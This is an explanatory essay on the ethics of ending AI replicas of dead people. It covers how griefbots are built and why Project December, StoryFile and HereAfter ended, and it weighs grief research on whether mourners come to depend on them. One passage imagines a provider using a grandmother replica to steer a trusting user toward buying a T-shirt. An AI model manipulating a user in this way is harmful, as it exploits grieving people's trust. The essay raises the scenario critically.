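# The ethics of retiring AI replicas of dead people that the bereaved depend on

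## What is an AI replica of a dead person, and what does ending one mean?

An AI replica of a dead person is a computer system that imitates that person in conversation. A bereaved relative or friend types or speaks to it, and it replies in the dead person's manner, sometimes in a copy of their voice. Common names for these systems are griefbot, deadbot and deathbot. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) prefer "thanabot" in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, and Morris and Brubaker (2024) introduced the term "generative ghosts" in the title of *Generative Ghosts*. An AI companion, by contrast, is a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner and that does not imitate anyone who has died.

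The early replicas were private projects. After Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, a tech entrepreneur, made a chatbot of him from thousands of their Telegram messages. About a year later James Vlahos made a "Dadbot" from interviews with his father, who had cancer, as Krueger and Osler recount in *Communing with the dead online*. Vlahos went on to found HereAfter, one of several companies that turned the idea into a service. The trade is still small. Justin Harrison, who founded the Californian company You, Only Virtual, puts its users only in the thousands, according to the 2026 magazine feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*

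Any of these systems can stop because the company fails, a supplier withdraws the underlying software, a card payment is declined, or someone in the family decides that the conversations have gone on long enough. Switching off a replica can mean different things, because a replica has several parts, often held by different people and companies. What a bereaved person loses depends on which part goes.

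### From source material to first conversation

*My AI Mom* (Kushner, 2025) describes how the journalist David Kushner and his mother, a 92-year-old counsellor who was alive and willing, built a replica of her with a start-up called Eternos. She first read 300 odd phrases into a laptop microphone ("We need a hiding place"), and the company used the recordings to make a synthetic voice with her inflections. She then told stories to an automated interviewer, and Kushner added transcripts of voice memos she had recorded over the years. Eternos told him it needed about ten hours of stories. Some weeks later, he logged on alone late at night and asked the program how it was. When it answered in his mother's voice, he put his face in his hands.

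Eternos accepted only living, consenting clients. Grieshaber and Hadero (2024) reported in *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives* that its first client was Michael Bommer, a German entrepreneur with terminal cancer, and that it charged $15,000 to set up a replica. But a replica can also be made for very little money and without the dead person's help. In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer living near Toronto, used a website called Project December, where an account cost $5, to make a replica of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier at 23. The site required a sample of something the character might say and an introductory paragraph, according to *The Simulation of Jessica*, Nieman Storyboard's annotated reprint of Jason Fagone's newspaper account. Barbeau found suitable samples among Pereira's old messages in a minute and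 spent an hour on the paragraph. It gave her dates of birth and death, mentioned her belief in astrology and numerology, and said that the conversation was between grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost.

The replica's text was generated by GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model produces text by estimating which words are likely to follow the words it has been given. Project December's customers all used the same few models, so the replica's resemblance to Pereira came from a handful of messages and one paragraph.

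### Recorded answers and generated answers

HereAfter used artificial intelligence to find recorded answers rather than compose new ones. The person who wanted to leave a replica answered a virtual interviewer's questions aloud and uploaded photographs. Relatives later spoke their own questions to the app, and it played back the recording that fitted best. A reporter who tried it found, in Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter*, that the replica could say only what its owner had already recorded. StoryFile does much the same with video.

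In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tested four services for about two days each, using their own recordings and messages. HereAfter and a similar app, Almaya, retrieved stored material, while You, Only Virtual and Séance AI wrote new sentences. You, Only Virtual builds what it calls a "Versona" from texts, emails, voice recordings and instructions that begin "You are…". When one of the researchers described herself in those instructions as funny, kind and devoted to her family, the replica kept repeating the phrase. Séance AI wrote formally when they gave it emails, and used emojis and exclamation marks when they gave it WhatsApp messages. Sometimes a system fabricated a "memory". Neither researcher was mourning the person imitated, so the test is better evidence of how the software works than of how it feels to a mourner.

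Morris and Brubaker use "generative ghost" only for systems of this second kind, which can produce new material in character, even about events after the person's death. The boundary is less sharp in practice. Eternos's program composed its replies, but its makers had tried to limit it to what the client had supplied. When Kushner's mother asked the replica of herself to name her favourite pianist, it replied that it did not have the answer.

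The distinction affects what a family keeps when a replica is retired. A family that receives a complete set of HereAfter recordings has every word the replica could have spoken, and loses only the ability to ask for them. The text messages used to build a generative replica, however, contain almost none of the sentences its user has heard from it.

Many people make replicas without using a specialist service. Robert Scott, in North Carolina, has created characters on the companion apps Paradot and Chai AI that imitate three daughters he lost, one of them through miscarriage. Grieshaber and Hadero report that he once had Paradot act out the school prom that his eldest never reached. A laboratory technician named Anthony paid $30 to make a version of his cousin on the companion platform Botify. A general assistant can also imitate a dead person. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*,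 Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 short descriptions of dead relatives and friends supplied by 16 volunteers, and found that the replies needed only light editing. They tried "reincarnation", in which the system speaks as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and "representation", in which it speaks about the person ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Several volunteers ignored the difference and chatted with both. The company running a platform may not know that these home-made replicas exist, so it can retire an old model or a little-used feature without realizing that it is ending someone's replica of a dead relative.

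### The layers, and which of them fails

Suppose that a man dies and his daughter has a company make a replica of him. She uploads four years of text messages and a dozen voicemails. These are the source material, the only part of the replica that her father made. The company uses them and a questionnaire she fills in to write a persona description of a man who drove buses, teased her and distrusted dentists. It uses the voicemails to make a voice model, which turns text into speech that sounds like him. Over the months, the system also stores a conversation memory, a record of what she has told it about her new job and her quarrel with her brother. A language model composes each reply. The provider, the company that runs the service, rents that model from an upstream supplier such as OpenAI. The daughter uses the replica through an account with a password and a monthly charge.

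Her father contributed nothing to the conversation memory, and there is no copy among the things he left, but it lets the replica pick up tonight where last night's conversation stopped. The memory may also affect how good the likeness is. Jason Gowin, a comedian in Pennsylvania who is still alive, used You, Only Virtual to make replicas of himself and his wife. Their ten-year-old son talks to his father's replica a few times a week and seldom to his mother's, and the family thinks his father's is the better likeness because it has been used more.

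| How the ending comes about | What fails | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| The provider closes | Everything on its servers: persona description, voice model, conversation memory, account | Source material, if the family kept copies or the provider hands them over |
| An upstream supplier withdraws or replaces its model | The language model, or a rented voice model | The other layers, which the provider can attach to a different model |
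| The subscription lapses | Account and payment | Every other layer, for as long as the provider stores it |
| The daughter has had enough | Nothing | Everything, until somebody decides what to do with it |
| A relative objects and the provider agrees | The source material, and whatever the provider derived from it | Copies on phones and laptops elsewhere |

A lapsed subscription is usually the easiest of these endings to reverse, and it may remove only part of a replica. NDTV's *AI replicas of the dead are reshaping how people deal with loss* reports that You, Only Virtual offers text conversation free and charges for features such as voice calls. Under those terms, a daughter who stopped paying would no longer hear her father's voice but could still exchange texts with a replica that used his turns of phrase.

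Problems with the supplier of the language model are harder to see from outside, because a replica can end, in the sense that matters to its user, while the service keeps running and charging. Fagone thought Project December could switch to GPT-J, a free and somewhat weaker substitute, if OpenAI shut it out, which OpenAI did shortly after he wrote this. The persona description survives such a switch word for word, but the replica's manner may not, because a different model will respond differently to the same description. Even a careful rebuild may not restore it. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that the choices involved in combining a dead person's data are fairly arbitrary, and that the same process a day later might give "an entirely different result".

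### Pause, archive, transfer and deletion

A retirement is an ending that somebody chooses and prepares, unlike an abrupt loss of service. If the daughter has the chance to choose and prepare the ending, four outcomes are open to her.

In a pause, contact stops but every layer stays in place. She might ask the provider to block her access until the spring. A pause can be reversed only while somebody keeps paying for storage, and if the supplier retires the language model in the meantime, she will come back to a different conversational partner.

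Archiving a replica means keeping the material and giving up the conversation. She would download the messages and voicemails, and possibly the transcripts of her talks with the replica. If she keeps both, she should store them separately, because in twenty years a grandchild could easily mistake an anecdote the replica generated for one the old man told. HereAfter's closure leads to an archive. In an undated notice, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, the company announces that it is shutting down and tells account holders to write in for their recordings.

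In a transfer, control passes to someone else, and the replica itself may continue unchanged. HereAfter let an authorised relative take over the payments. Eternos's founder, Robert LoCascio, told Grieshaber and Hadero that a client's family could inherit the rights to a replica like any other asset. The problem with transferring a generative replica is its memory of conversations. If the daughter hands the account to her brother, he may also receive what she said about him. Stoyanovich similarly says that different users of the same dead person's replica need separate versions so that information does not leak from one to another.

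Deleting a replica first requires deciding what to erase. The provider can destroy the persona description, the voice model and the conversation memory while the father's voicemails remain on a phone. Anyone with that phone can use them to make another replica of him, but the two years of conversation can't be recreated. The daughter could also archive the source material and delete the rest.

### Donor, holder and user

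It is hard to say who should make this decision, but it helps to know who is involved. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, two Cambridge researchers whose scheme Morris and Brubaker summarise, distinguish three roles. The data donor is the dead person whose messages and recordings went into the replica. The data recipient, or holder, is whoever has those materials now. The service interactant, or user, is the person who talks to the replica. In the example, the father is the donor and his widow, who kept his phone, is the holder. The daughter is the user, and she needed her mother's cooperation to begin.

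One person can fill two of these roles. Barbeau had Pereira's messages on his own accounts, so he was both holder and user and could build the replica in a night without asking anybody. A living donor can also be a user, as the Freethink reporter was when he interviewed a replica of himself.

People outside the three roles also have a stake. Kuyda released the Mazurenko chatbot to the public, and his friends and family had mixed reactions. Pereira had a mother and two sisters. These affected relatives, who include friends and partners, may never have opened the app but may still care deeply about what happens to it.

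### Four ideas from grief research

Early theories of grief held that mourners pass through stages towards detachment from the dead. Dennis Klass and colleagues challenged this with the idea of continuing bonds. The review *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* follows them in defining such a bond as an ongoing inner relationship with the person who died. It mostly takes ordinary forms, such as keeping possessions, looking at photographs, telling stories about the dead and sometimes speaking to them. *Still With Me?*, a study of a questionnaire on continuing bonds, notes that researchers still dispute whether these bonds are simply a healthy part of grief or can also hold a mourner back. Krueger and Osler think that replicas could support the bond for some people by keeping up habits of intimacy. Because the bond is the mourner's own inner relationship, a company can end the replica without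 ending the bond, although doing so may well disturb it.

*My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* explains Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model, in which bereaved people face strain from both the loss itself and the work of restoration, such as finding out who will now do the taxes. They move back and forth between the two, sometimes confronting each and sometimes avoiding it, and the model treats this movement as part of coping. A replica might help with either. The daughter may play her father's voice in order to cry, or ask the replica how he would have handled the landlord. An unannounced shutdown forces her back to the loss at a time she did not choose.

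Prolonged grief disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires intense longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them. These symptoms must seriously impair daily life, go beyond what the mourner's culture expects, and last at least six months under the World Health Organization's manual or at least twelve under the American one. *When the body speaks of loss* reports estimates that 3 to 10% of bereaved adults have the disorder. A person who talks to a replica every evening may or may not have it, because talking to a replica is not among the criteria.

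The psychologist Pauline Boss introduced the idea of ambiguous loss for what she called "an unclear loss", in which someone is missing physically or psychologically but not both. *Total pain in the indirect victims of the desaparecidos* applies it to the families of people who disappeared in Latin America, whose injury continues because nobody can tell them what happened. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies the idea to AI companions, and sketches one shaped like a cloud whose limited life is plain from the start. Melissa Lunardini, a clinician at the grief-support service Help Texts, warns that people who lose access to a replica may feel that they have lost the person twice. This second loss can be ambiguous even when the first was not. For example, a daughter who knows that her father is dead would not know whether his replica is gone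 if the login page failed one evening without explanation.

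## How have replicas of the dead ended so far?

The best-documented ending is that of Project December, whose language model OpenAI withdrew in 2021. Joshua Barbeau's replica of Jessica Pereira ran on that service. He knew from the start that it would not last indefinitely, but OpenAI, a company he had no dealings with, could also end it by withdrawing the model.

### Project December's built-in limit

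Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, wrote the program in August 2020. He called it his "vacation project" in *Project December is out now* (Rohrer, 2020), a 3 September post on the forum of one of his games. The program offered ready-made characters, including a Shakespeare impersonator and a friendly companion named Samantha, and customers could also write their own. Rohrer had not expected anyone to use it to imitate a dead relative. The program used GPT-3, which OpenAI was restricting to approved testers. Rohrer wasn't supposed to have access, but according to Nieman Storyboard he used a login that one of his Twitter followers had sent him.

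GPT-3 was expensive. Rohrer told the podcast site CodeNewbie that OpenAI charged for both the words a program sent to the model and the words the model sent back. A chatbot has to resend the conversation so far with each new message, because the model otherwise has no record of it, so Rohrer paid for the same words repeatedly. He knew that the creator of AI Dungeon, a text game, had run up computing bills of $20,000 a month by offering free demonstrations.

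Rohrer's solution was to give every bot a fixed lifespan. A $5 account came with 1,000 credits, and customers chose how many to spend on a bot before sending the first message. They could not add more later. GPT-3 used credits six times as fast as its predecessor, GPT-2, and Rohrer estimated that 100 credits bought about 16 replies. A battery indicator on the screen ran down from 100%. At about 20%, the bot started to lose coherence and static gradually spread across the window. Then the site displayed a red message saying that the "matrix", its word for a bot, was dead, and the program wiped the bot's memory of the conversation. Rohrer said the fixed lifespan let customers know the price in advance. He also liked the emotional effect of having to say goodbye.

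Barbeau gave Pereira's replica 1,000 credits, most of what he had left. According to *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), his first conversation with it began in the early hours of 24 September 2020 and lasted more than ten hours, with breaks for sleep. It left the replica's battery at 55%. He could have bought more credits and started again from the same messages and paragraph. But Rohrer had set the model to choose its words with a lot of randomness, so a second bot would have said different things and might have seemed like a different person. Barbeau did not think he could cope with a Jessica who was angry with him. He told Fagone that restarting her like a video game would "cheapen the whole thing".

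He had also seen a bot called Samantha die. It generated pleas for him to save its life as the screen filled with glitches, and the scene disturbed him even though he wasn't fond of it. So he rationed his conversations with the replica of Pereira. Nieman Storyboard's reprint of the last part of the feature describes one that lasted a few minutes, another on Pereira's birthday, and another on an evening when he had quarrelled with friends. By March 2021 the battery was at 33%, and he was saving the rest in case he really needed it. To his surprise, on most days he didn't. On 3 March, the day after his own birthday, he talked to it for about 20 minutes and stopped while there was still charge left, without saying a final goodbye. He had already saved transcripts of several of the conversations as image files.

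The limit gave Barbeau fair warning and some control over the timing, which few users of a replica get. But letting the replica run down meant a death scene, which he badly wanted to avoid and could avoid only by leaving the last conversation unfinished.

### OpenAI's conditions and Rohrer's refusal

Pereira's sister Amanda, who read part of the transcript, wrote to Fagone before the feature appeared and asked whether Barbeau would have to grieve again, this time for an AI, if the program became inaccessible. The *San Francisco Chronicle* published the feature on 23 July 2021. Less than six weeks later, Project December was losing its access to GPT-3.

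The publicity brought a surge of interest in the service, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which draws on reporting by The Register, says that within days of the feature OpenAI raised concerns about customers training bots to be racist or overtly sexual. OpenAI's conditions included an automated monitoring tool. After the warning but before the cut-off, Rohrer told CodeNewbie that OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag the troubling ones. He refused. On 1 September, in a tweet that Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduced, he announced that Samantha's "death sentence" had arrived by email. The companion ran for a while on weaker models, and then Rohrer shut it down himself.

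OpenAI did not answer The Register's questions and had made nobody available to Fagone, so its reasons have to be inferred from its general rules and Rohrer's account. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's documentation on the risks, such as a chatbot giving false information in a medical emergency or distressing someone by encouraging self-harm. A two-line answer elsewhere on the forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, rules out all open-ended chatbots, partly because of the risk of "people becoming attached". One developer in the longer thread complained that the rules also banned replies that were not platonic, and suspected that OpenAI simply feared bad publicity. Such a ban would have applied to the replica of Barbeau's fiancée, which told him he was sexy. In November 2021, after the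 dispute, OpenAI said it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

Rohrer objected mainly on privacy grounds. He told The Register that talking to a bot was "the most private conversation you can have", since no other person took part. He normally stayed out of his customers' conversations, and when Fagone needed to verify Barbeau's transcripts, Rohrer looked at the account only with Barbeau's permission. He also argued that his customers were adults who could decide what to type, and called the idea that chatbots could be dangerous "laughable".

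The privacy objection has held up better than the other objection. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that in January 2026 Google and the companion company Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits, including one from the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. The chatbot was an AI companion, not a replica of a dead person, but the case involved the kind of harm OpenAI had cited as a reason for its rules.

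If people do become attached to such bots, however, as OpenAI worried they would, a supplier has reason to treat existing bots gently as well as to refuse new ones. The statements on OpenAI's forum cover only the reason to refuse new ones. Because each Project December bot had a fixed allowance that nobody could top up, OpenAI could have barred new bots and let the existing ones run down. Unmonitored conversations would then have continued for a while, perhaps a long while where a user was hoarding credits, as Barbeau was. Neither Futurism nor Gadgets 360 mentions either side offering this.

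It is unclear what became of the remaining third of Pereira's replica. Futurism's headline presents the cut-off as the replica's end, and its article describes the replica as a customised Samantha. But Barbeau had built a separate bot from Pereira's messages, and the last conversation Fagone reports took place six months before OpenAI's cut-off. If Barbeau went back to the replica after the cut-off, another model would have had to generate its replies.

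Project December itself returned. Grieshaber and Hadero found that by June 2024 it was charging customers $10 to simulate a text conversation with a person they had described in a questionnaire. They do not name the model it used, but Rohrer had connected GPT-J, the free substitute, before OpenAI shut him out, so the service had another model to run on.

### StoryFile's bankruptcy

StoryFile, which plays back recorded video answers, filed for Chapter 11 on 5 May 2024. This American procedure lets a company in financial trouble keep trading while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Westfair Online reports that the court papers listed assets of $1.5 million and liabilities of $10.5 million. The company had grown quickly in 2021 and 2022 on money from its founders' friends and relatives, and its interim chief executive, James Fong, stated in an affidavit that it had continued to "hemorrhage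 cash". About $4.5 million of the debt was unsecured, so those creditors had no claim on particular assets. Nearly all of that was loans, legal fees and suppliers' bills. Another $150,000 was for refunds.

A customer waiting for a refund is therefore an ordinary creditor who is owed a sum of money. It is much less clear what claim a widow has if she has paid in full and only wants to keep seeing her husband's interviews, or at least to have copies. Fong told Grieshaber and Hadero that the company was setting up a "fail-safe" that would give families access to all their materials if it went out of business.

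This fallback would be close to a full remedy for a service built on recordings. But StoryFile promised to build it only after entering bankruptcy, when it owed seven times what it owned and its lenders had first claim on its assets. The promise would have been worth more in 2021, when the company had money to spend.

In September 2024 the US Trustee's Office, which oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, asked the judge to reject StoryFile's proposed bidding procedures for the sale, according to Law360's *StoryFile, Inc*. StoryFile (2025) announced in February that Key 7 Investment Company, an Alabama firm, had acquired its assets through the bankruptcy. Key 7 was already StoryFile's largest secured creditor. Court papers put the debt at $1.25 million, though Key 7 had sued in early 2024 claiming nearly $2 million.

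It is unclear whether the old company or the new owner ever built the fail-safe, or whether any family lost access in the meantime. StoryFile's case is good evidence that a provider of replicas can run out of money, but not that any replica became unavailable as a result.

### Eternos and the other services in 2026

Michael Bommer, the first client of Eternos, had a few weeks to live when Grieshaber and Hadero visited him in Berlin in 2024. He had built his replica in two months with the company's founder, Robert LoCascio, a friend and former colleague. He told his wife, Anett, to think of it as something in a drawer, which she could take out if she needed it and otherwise leave there.

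Unlike a thing in a drawer, though, this replica needed upkeep. It combined Eternos's own model with models from Meta, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral AI. Having several suppliers made Eternos less vulnerable than Project December had been to a decision by any one of them, but somebody still had to keep the system running and replace the parts that suppliers retired. LoCascio said of the rights to a replica that the technology companies "can't get their hands on it", but owning a replica does not oblige a supplier to keep its model available.

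Anett Bommer was unsure whether she would use the replica of her husband. At least at first, she could more easily picture herself on the sofa with a glass of wine and one of his old sweaters. The report ends before his death, so it doesn't cover what she did afterwards, and it is still unclear what has happened to the replica.

The 2026 magazine feature lists Eternos, HereAfter and StoryFile as start-ups that offer avatars or conversational AI trained on a dead person's data, but this is weak evidence that any of them is still open to customers. HereAfter announced in an undated notice that it is closing, so either the notice came after the feature or the feature's list was out of date. There is much better evidence that You, Only Virtual is still open, because the reporter spoke to Jason Gowin's replica on a video call and interviewed the founder, Justin Harrison, who still talks to a replica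 of his mother once or twice a month. In June 2024, Séance AI was offering free text séances and charging $10 for extras such as a voice, and Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tested it for their 2025 paper. It is uncertain whether Séance AI or Project December is still running in late 2026.

Some users of the surviving services don't expect them to end. Harrison is confident that his mother's replica will always be there. Gowin's son Jayce feels the same about his father's replica, saying "he'll always be there whenever you want him." The family has permanent free access because it helped test the product, but that access can last only as long as the company does.

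### Which causes are documented

| Cause | Case | Documented or foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream supplier withdraws | Project December, 2021 | Documented: the service lost GPT-3 and later reopened |
| Provider closes | HereAfter | Documented: the company announced its closure and offered recordings |
| Provider runs out of money | StoryFile, 2024–25 | Bankruptcy documented; loss of a replica only foreseen |
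| Built-in limit | Project December's credits | Documented for bots in general; Barbeau stopped short of it |
| Change of business | StoryFile under Key 7 | Foreseen |
| Unpaid subscription | You, Only Virtual's paid features | Foreseen |
| User's choice | Anthony's replica of his cousin | Under consideration in 2026 |
| Relatives' objection | The families of Pereira and of Anthony's cousin | Disapproval, but no ending |

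These cases are a poor guide to how common each cause is, because a bankruptcy produces court papers and a dispute with OpenAI produces tweets and headlines, but a reporter wouldn't come across a declined card. Missed payments and cancellations may well have ended more replicas than all the corporate events in the table combined.

A change of business is also easy to miss because the company stays open. StoryFile's announcement of its new ownership lists video conversations with "history makers, business leaders, virtual helpers and thinkers", which doesn't obviously include dead relatives. This doesn't prove that the new owner has dropped families, but it shows how a replica could lose its place in a company's plans without any failure. The grief clinician Melissa Lunardini asks what would happen to users' data if a company restructured or closed.

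Anthony's case comes closest to an ending by choice. Almost two years after his cousin's death, he is thinking of cancelling the Botify subscription that keeps the replica running. He feels he is outgrowing it, but he is afraid of forgetting the memories he goes over with it. If he cancels, it will look much the same to Botify as when a customer stops paying, although the two would be very different for Anthony.

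Relatives disapproved in both families whose views are on record, but neither family ended the replica. Anthony's family disliked the idea at first and became more accepting. Pereira's mother and sisters learned of her replica only when the *Chronicle* asked Barbeau for an interview, after he had already had his longest conversation with it. Her mother was glad if it comforted him but did not want to read the transcript. Her sister Amanda read it, recognised something of Pereira's texting style, and doubted that this was a healthy way to cope. They still consented to the interview.

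The only restriction in that case came from Barbeau. Nieman Storyboard reports that he asked Fagone to leave one sentence of his introductory paragraph out of the newspaper because he worried that strangers would type it into the site and create their own versions of Jessica.

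## Do the bereaved come to depend on replicas, and does that help or harm them?

By March 2021, Joshua Barbeau was saving the remaining charge on the replica of Jessica Pereira, which suggests that he still relied on its being available, although a log of his visits would have suggested that he had nearly finished with it.

### What counts as dependence

People who worry about dependence on replicas may mean frequent use, distress without access, or social withdrawal. Frequent use is the easiest to measure because a provider can count logins, but a widow might talk to a replica of her husband every night and still hardly miss it during a fortnight away. Distress without access can be severe even in someone who seldom opens the app but counts on being able to. Social withdrawal might involve a mourner who stops phoning her friends because the replica is easier company. Grief alone can also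 make people withdraw, so an isolated user may have been isolated before she started using the replica.

Here, a user depends on a replica if losing it would cause her serious distress or leave her unable to do something she now does with its help, such as get to sleep or feel that her husband is still part of her life. Frequent use is at most a sign of dependence, and withdrawal is one of the harms dependence might cause.

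Dependence in this sense isn't automatically bad, since people also depend on their spouses and their medication. One woman who had made a replica of her grandmother told researchers it was "like a crutch that can support me for a moment". The disagreement is about whether replicas support people while they recover from grief, as a crutch does while a leg heals, or hinder their recovery.

### What users have told researchers

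The woman with the crutch was one of 26 people in China interviewed for *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), the fullest study so far of people who have used replicas for months. The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, recruited the participants through social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and spoke to each by audio call for 40 minutes to an hour. All had talked to a replica for at least a month, half of them for six months or less and nine for a year or more. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so most were not customers of a company that specialises in replicas.

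Most of them reported emotional relief. Some had turned to a replica because living people didn't want to hear any more. When one woman tried to tell a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered, "What's done is done, you have to move forward." Others were afraid of wearing their friends out. In such cases the replica may have taken over conversations that friends had already declined, rather than drawing people away from their friends. Another woman felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought that death might be a mercy. Talking to the replica felt to her like being forgiven, and it helped even though she knew it wasn't real.

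The participants were also wary. A 20-year-old man who had made a replica of a friend with ChatGPT was afraid of investing his feelings in it and then getting hurt again when he remembered what it was. Some limited their use of the replicas and grew uneasy when a replica seemed about to replace living company. The replicas' mistakes often helped participants keep their distance, because a reply that contradicted a real memory reminded them that they were not talking to the dead person. But one man whose replica of his uncle kept forgetting things reasoned that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age.

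Li and Lan think there is more cause for concern when a user has difficulty disengaging, persistently avoids the reality of the loss or depends emotionally on the system, but they did not measure any of these. Their interview guide included questions about how often people used the replica and whether they had considered stopping, but the published paper gives no counts of the answers. The paper is good evidence that users worry about dependence, but provides little evidence of how many are dependent.

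The University of Colorado Boulder study looked at a much shorter experience. Manning and colleagues gave each of their 16 volunteers about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and another 20 with a version that spoke about them. They chatted over Zoom, and each reply took 60 to 90 seconds because a researcher had to paste the message into ChatGPT and check its response. The volunteers knew the researcher was there, but some still reacted strongly. One woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the replica for keeping the promise.

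Dependence could not develop in this study's 20-minute sessions, so the study offers only predictions about it. One man imagined using the replica for months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become". A woman who preferred the first-person version worried that she would come to rely on the voice. She also feared for her brother, who months after the death was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought he could get addicted to looking for an explanation, and that "no answer would ever be enough".

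The volunteers mostly had such fears for other people, which Manning and colleagues attributed to general anxieties about AI. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a 2026 interview study, similarly found that participants hoped replicas would bring comfort but feared dependency and impaired social functioning. This agreement adds little to the evidence, because people can share a fear that none of them has seen come true.

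The earliest of the user studies is *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023). According to Undark (2024), the researchers interviewed ten people who were using chatbots to cope with a death, but only five of them talked to a simulation of the person they had lost. The others used chatbots in different roles, such as a friend. Li and Lan cite the study as evidence that replicas can give mourners a sense of unconditional presence and a private place to talk. A study with five replica users can show that some people have this experience, but not how common it is.

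The larger studies also include almost nobody mourning a partner or a child. Of the 42 people in the Fudan and Colorado samples, 23 had lost a grandparent, one had lost a boyfriend, and none was mourning a spouse or a child. The death of a grandparent can be very painful, but it doesn't usually leave the mourner living alone. Robert Scott made replicas of daughters and Barbeau made one of his fiancée, so the best-known users are mourning losses that these studies hardly cover. Evidence that replicas are mostly harmless for grandchildren would therefore not show that they are harmless for widows.

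### The argument that dependence harms

Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, argues in detail that replicas are likely to harm mourners. Earlier ethical writing had concentrated on the dignity of the dead, but she turned to the living because they feel the effects directly.

Her argument starts with the ordinary ways people manage their moods, such as making one playlist for running and another for winding down. A replica is a more powerful tool of the same kind because it answers. A mourner who turns to it whenever she feels a surge of grief gets relief, but may come to feel that she can't cope with the next surge alone.

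The replica may also change the mourner's bond with the dead person. Drawing on Thomas Fuchs's work on grief, Lindemann holds that this bond normally moves inward and becomes a comforting presence that the mourner can be sure of keeping. A replica leaves part of the bond outside the mourner, in a commercial product. Lindemann calls this a "pseudo-bond" and considers it less secure, because losing the product would mean losing part of the connection. Her example is Stella, a fictional character who talks every night to a replica of her grandmother Jean. Stella comes from earlier work by Krueger and Osler, who presented the same ritual as a comfort.

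Fuchs also describes mourners as living for a time in two worlds, one with the dead person in it and one without. In successful grief the two merge. Lindemann imagines texting a replica of her father whenever she would once have texted him. She would know he was dead but would not have to adapt fully to a world without him. She thinks this could stall grief that would otherwise have resolved and put some users at risk of prolonged grief disorder. Because a replica is always patient and available, its user might also start to find real people disappointing.

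She concludes from these effects that replicas threaten the autonomy of the bereaved and also their dignity, which requires that nobody harm their psychological health unnecessarily. Someone who can't face quitting can't easily refuse a price rise. A provider could also exploit a user's trust. The replica of Stella's grandmother might send Stella a link to a T-shirt with a note saying it would look gorgeous on her, and Stella would probably look because she trusted her grandmother's taste.

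Lindemann acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence of how replicas affect grief, and the later user studies have not measured it. She raises two objections that need separate answers. The objection about autonomy is mostly about the provider, which sets the price and can alter the replica or switch it off. Most of this problem would disappear if a family ran the replica on its own computer, even if they relied on it heavily. The objection about stalled grief would apply even to a free, permanent replica. It is the better reason for ending a replica for the user's own good, but it also most needs evidence.

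Her account of dignity also has a weakness. She treats dignity as something realised in a person's own experience of it, which makes it hard to say that a user who feels comforted, and whose life is otherwise going well, has lost dignity.

Lindemann allows that replicas might help people whose grief is already stuck, so she proposes regulating them as medical devices rather than banning them. She describes a Korean mother with prolonged grief who met an avatar of her dead daughter in virtual reality. The mother seemed to find the meeting both distressing and comforting, and felt that she could finally say goodbye. Because this was a single meeting with a scripted avatar, it is much better evidence for giving some mourners a planned farewell than for giving them a conversation every night.

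### The case for habits of intimacy

Krueger and Osler are more hopeful because they consider what a mourner has lost besides the person. When someone comes home after a bad day, their partner might pour them a glass of wine, ask about it, and share their outrage at a colleague's remark or suggest that the colleague meant no harm. The conversation changes what the day meant to them. Krueger and Osler call such routines habits of intimacy, which include conversation, help with managing emotions and a sense of shared time. A replica that answers in a familiar style might restore a little of each while the mourner gets used to a changed life.

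Krueger and Osler's evidence comes mainly from what friends and relatives of Roman Mazurenko told a journalist about the chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda made of him. One friend regularly complained to it about work. Another used its "advice" option and felt he was getting to know Mazurenko better. Krueger and Osler also think a replica can help just by being available. They cite research in which mourners were comforted to know they could return to a dead person's Facebook page whenever they liked. Barbeau's unused charge may have comforted him in the same way, and if so, he could depend on the replica and still be getting better.

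The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben object that mourners will use replicas to replace the dead instead of remembering them. Stokes compares a memorial profile to a dead pet that has been stuffed, and an avatar to a new pet of the same breed with the old one's name. Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong but doubt that most users want to. They argue that a user can tell a replica about her day but feels the "thin reciprocity" of the exchange, because the replica has no day of its own to tell her about. They also compare talking to a replica to make-believe, like the imaginary arguments people have always had with dead parents. They think the incomplete likeness encourages the mourner to accept that the relationship has changed.

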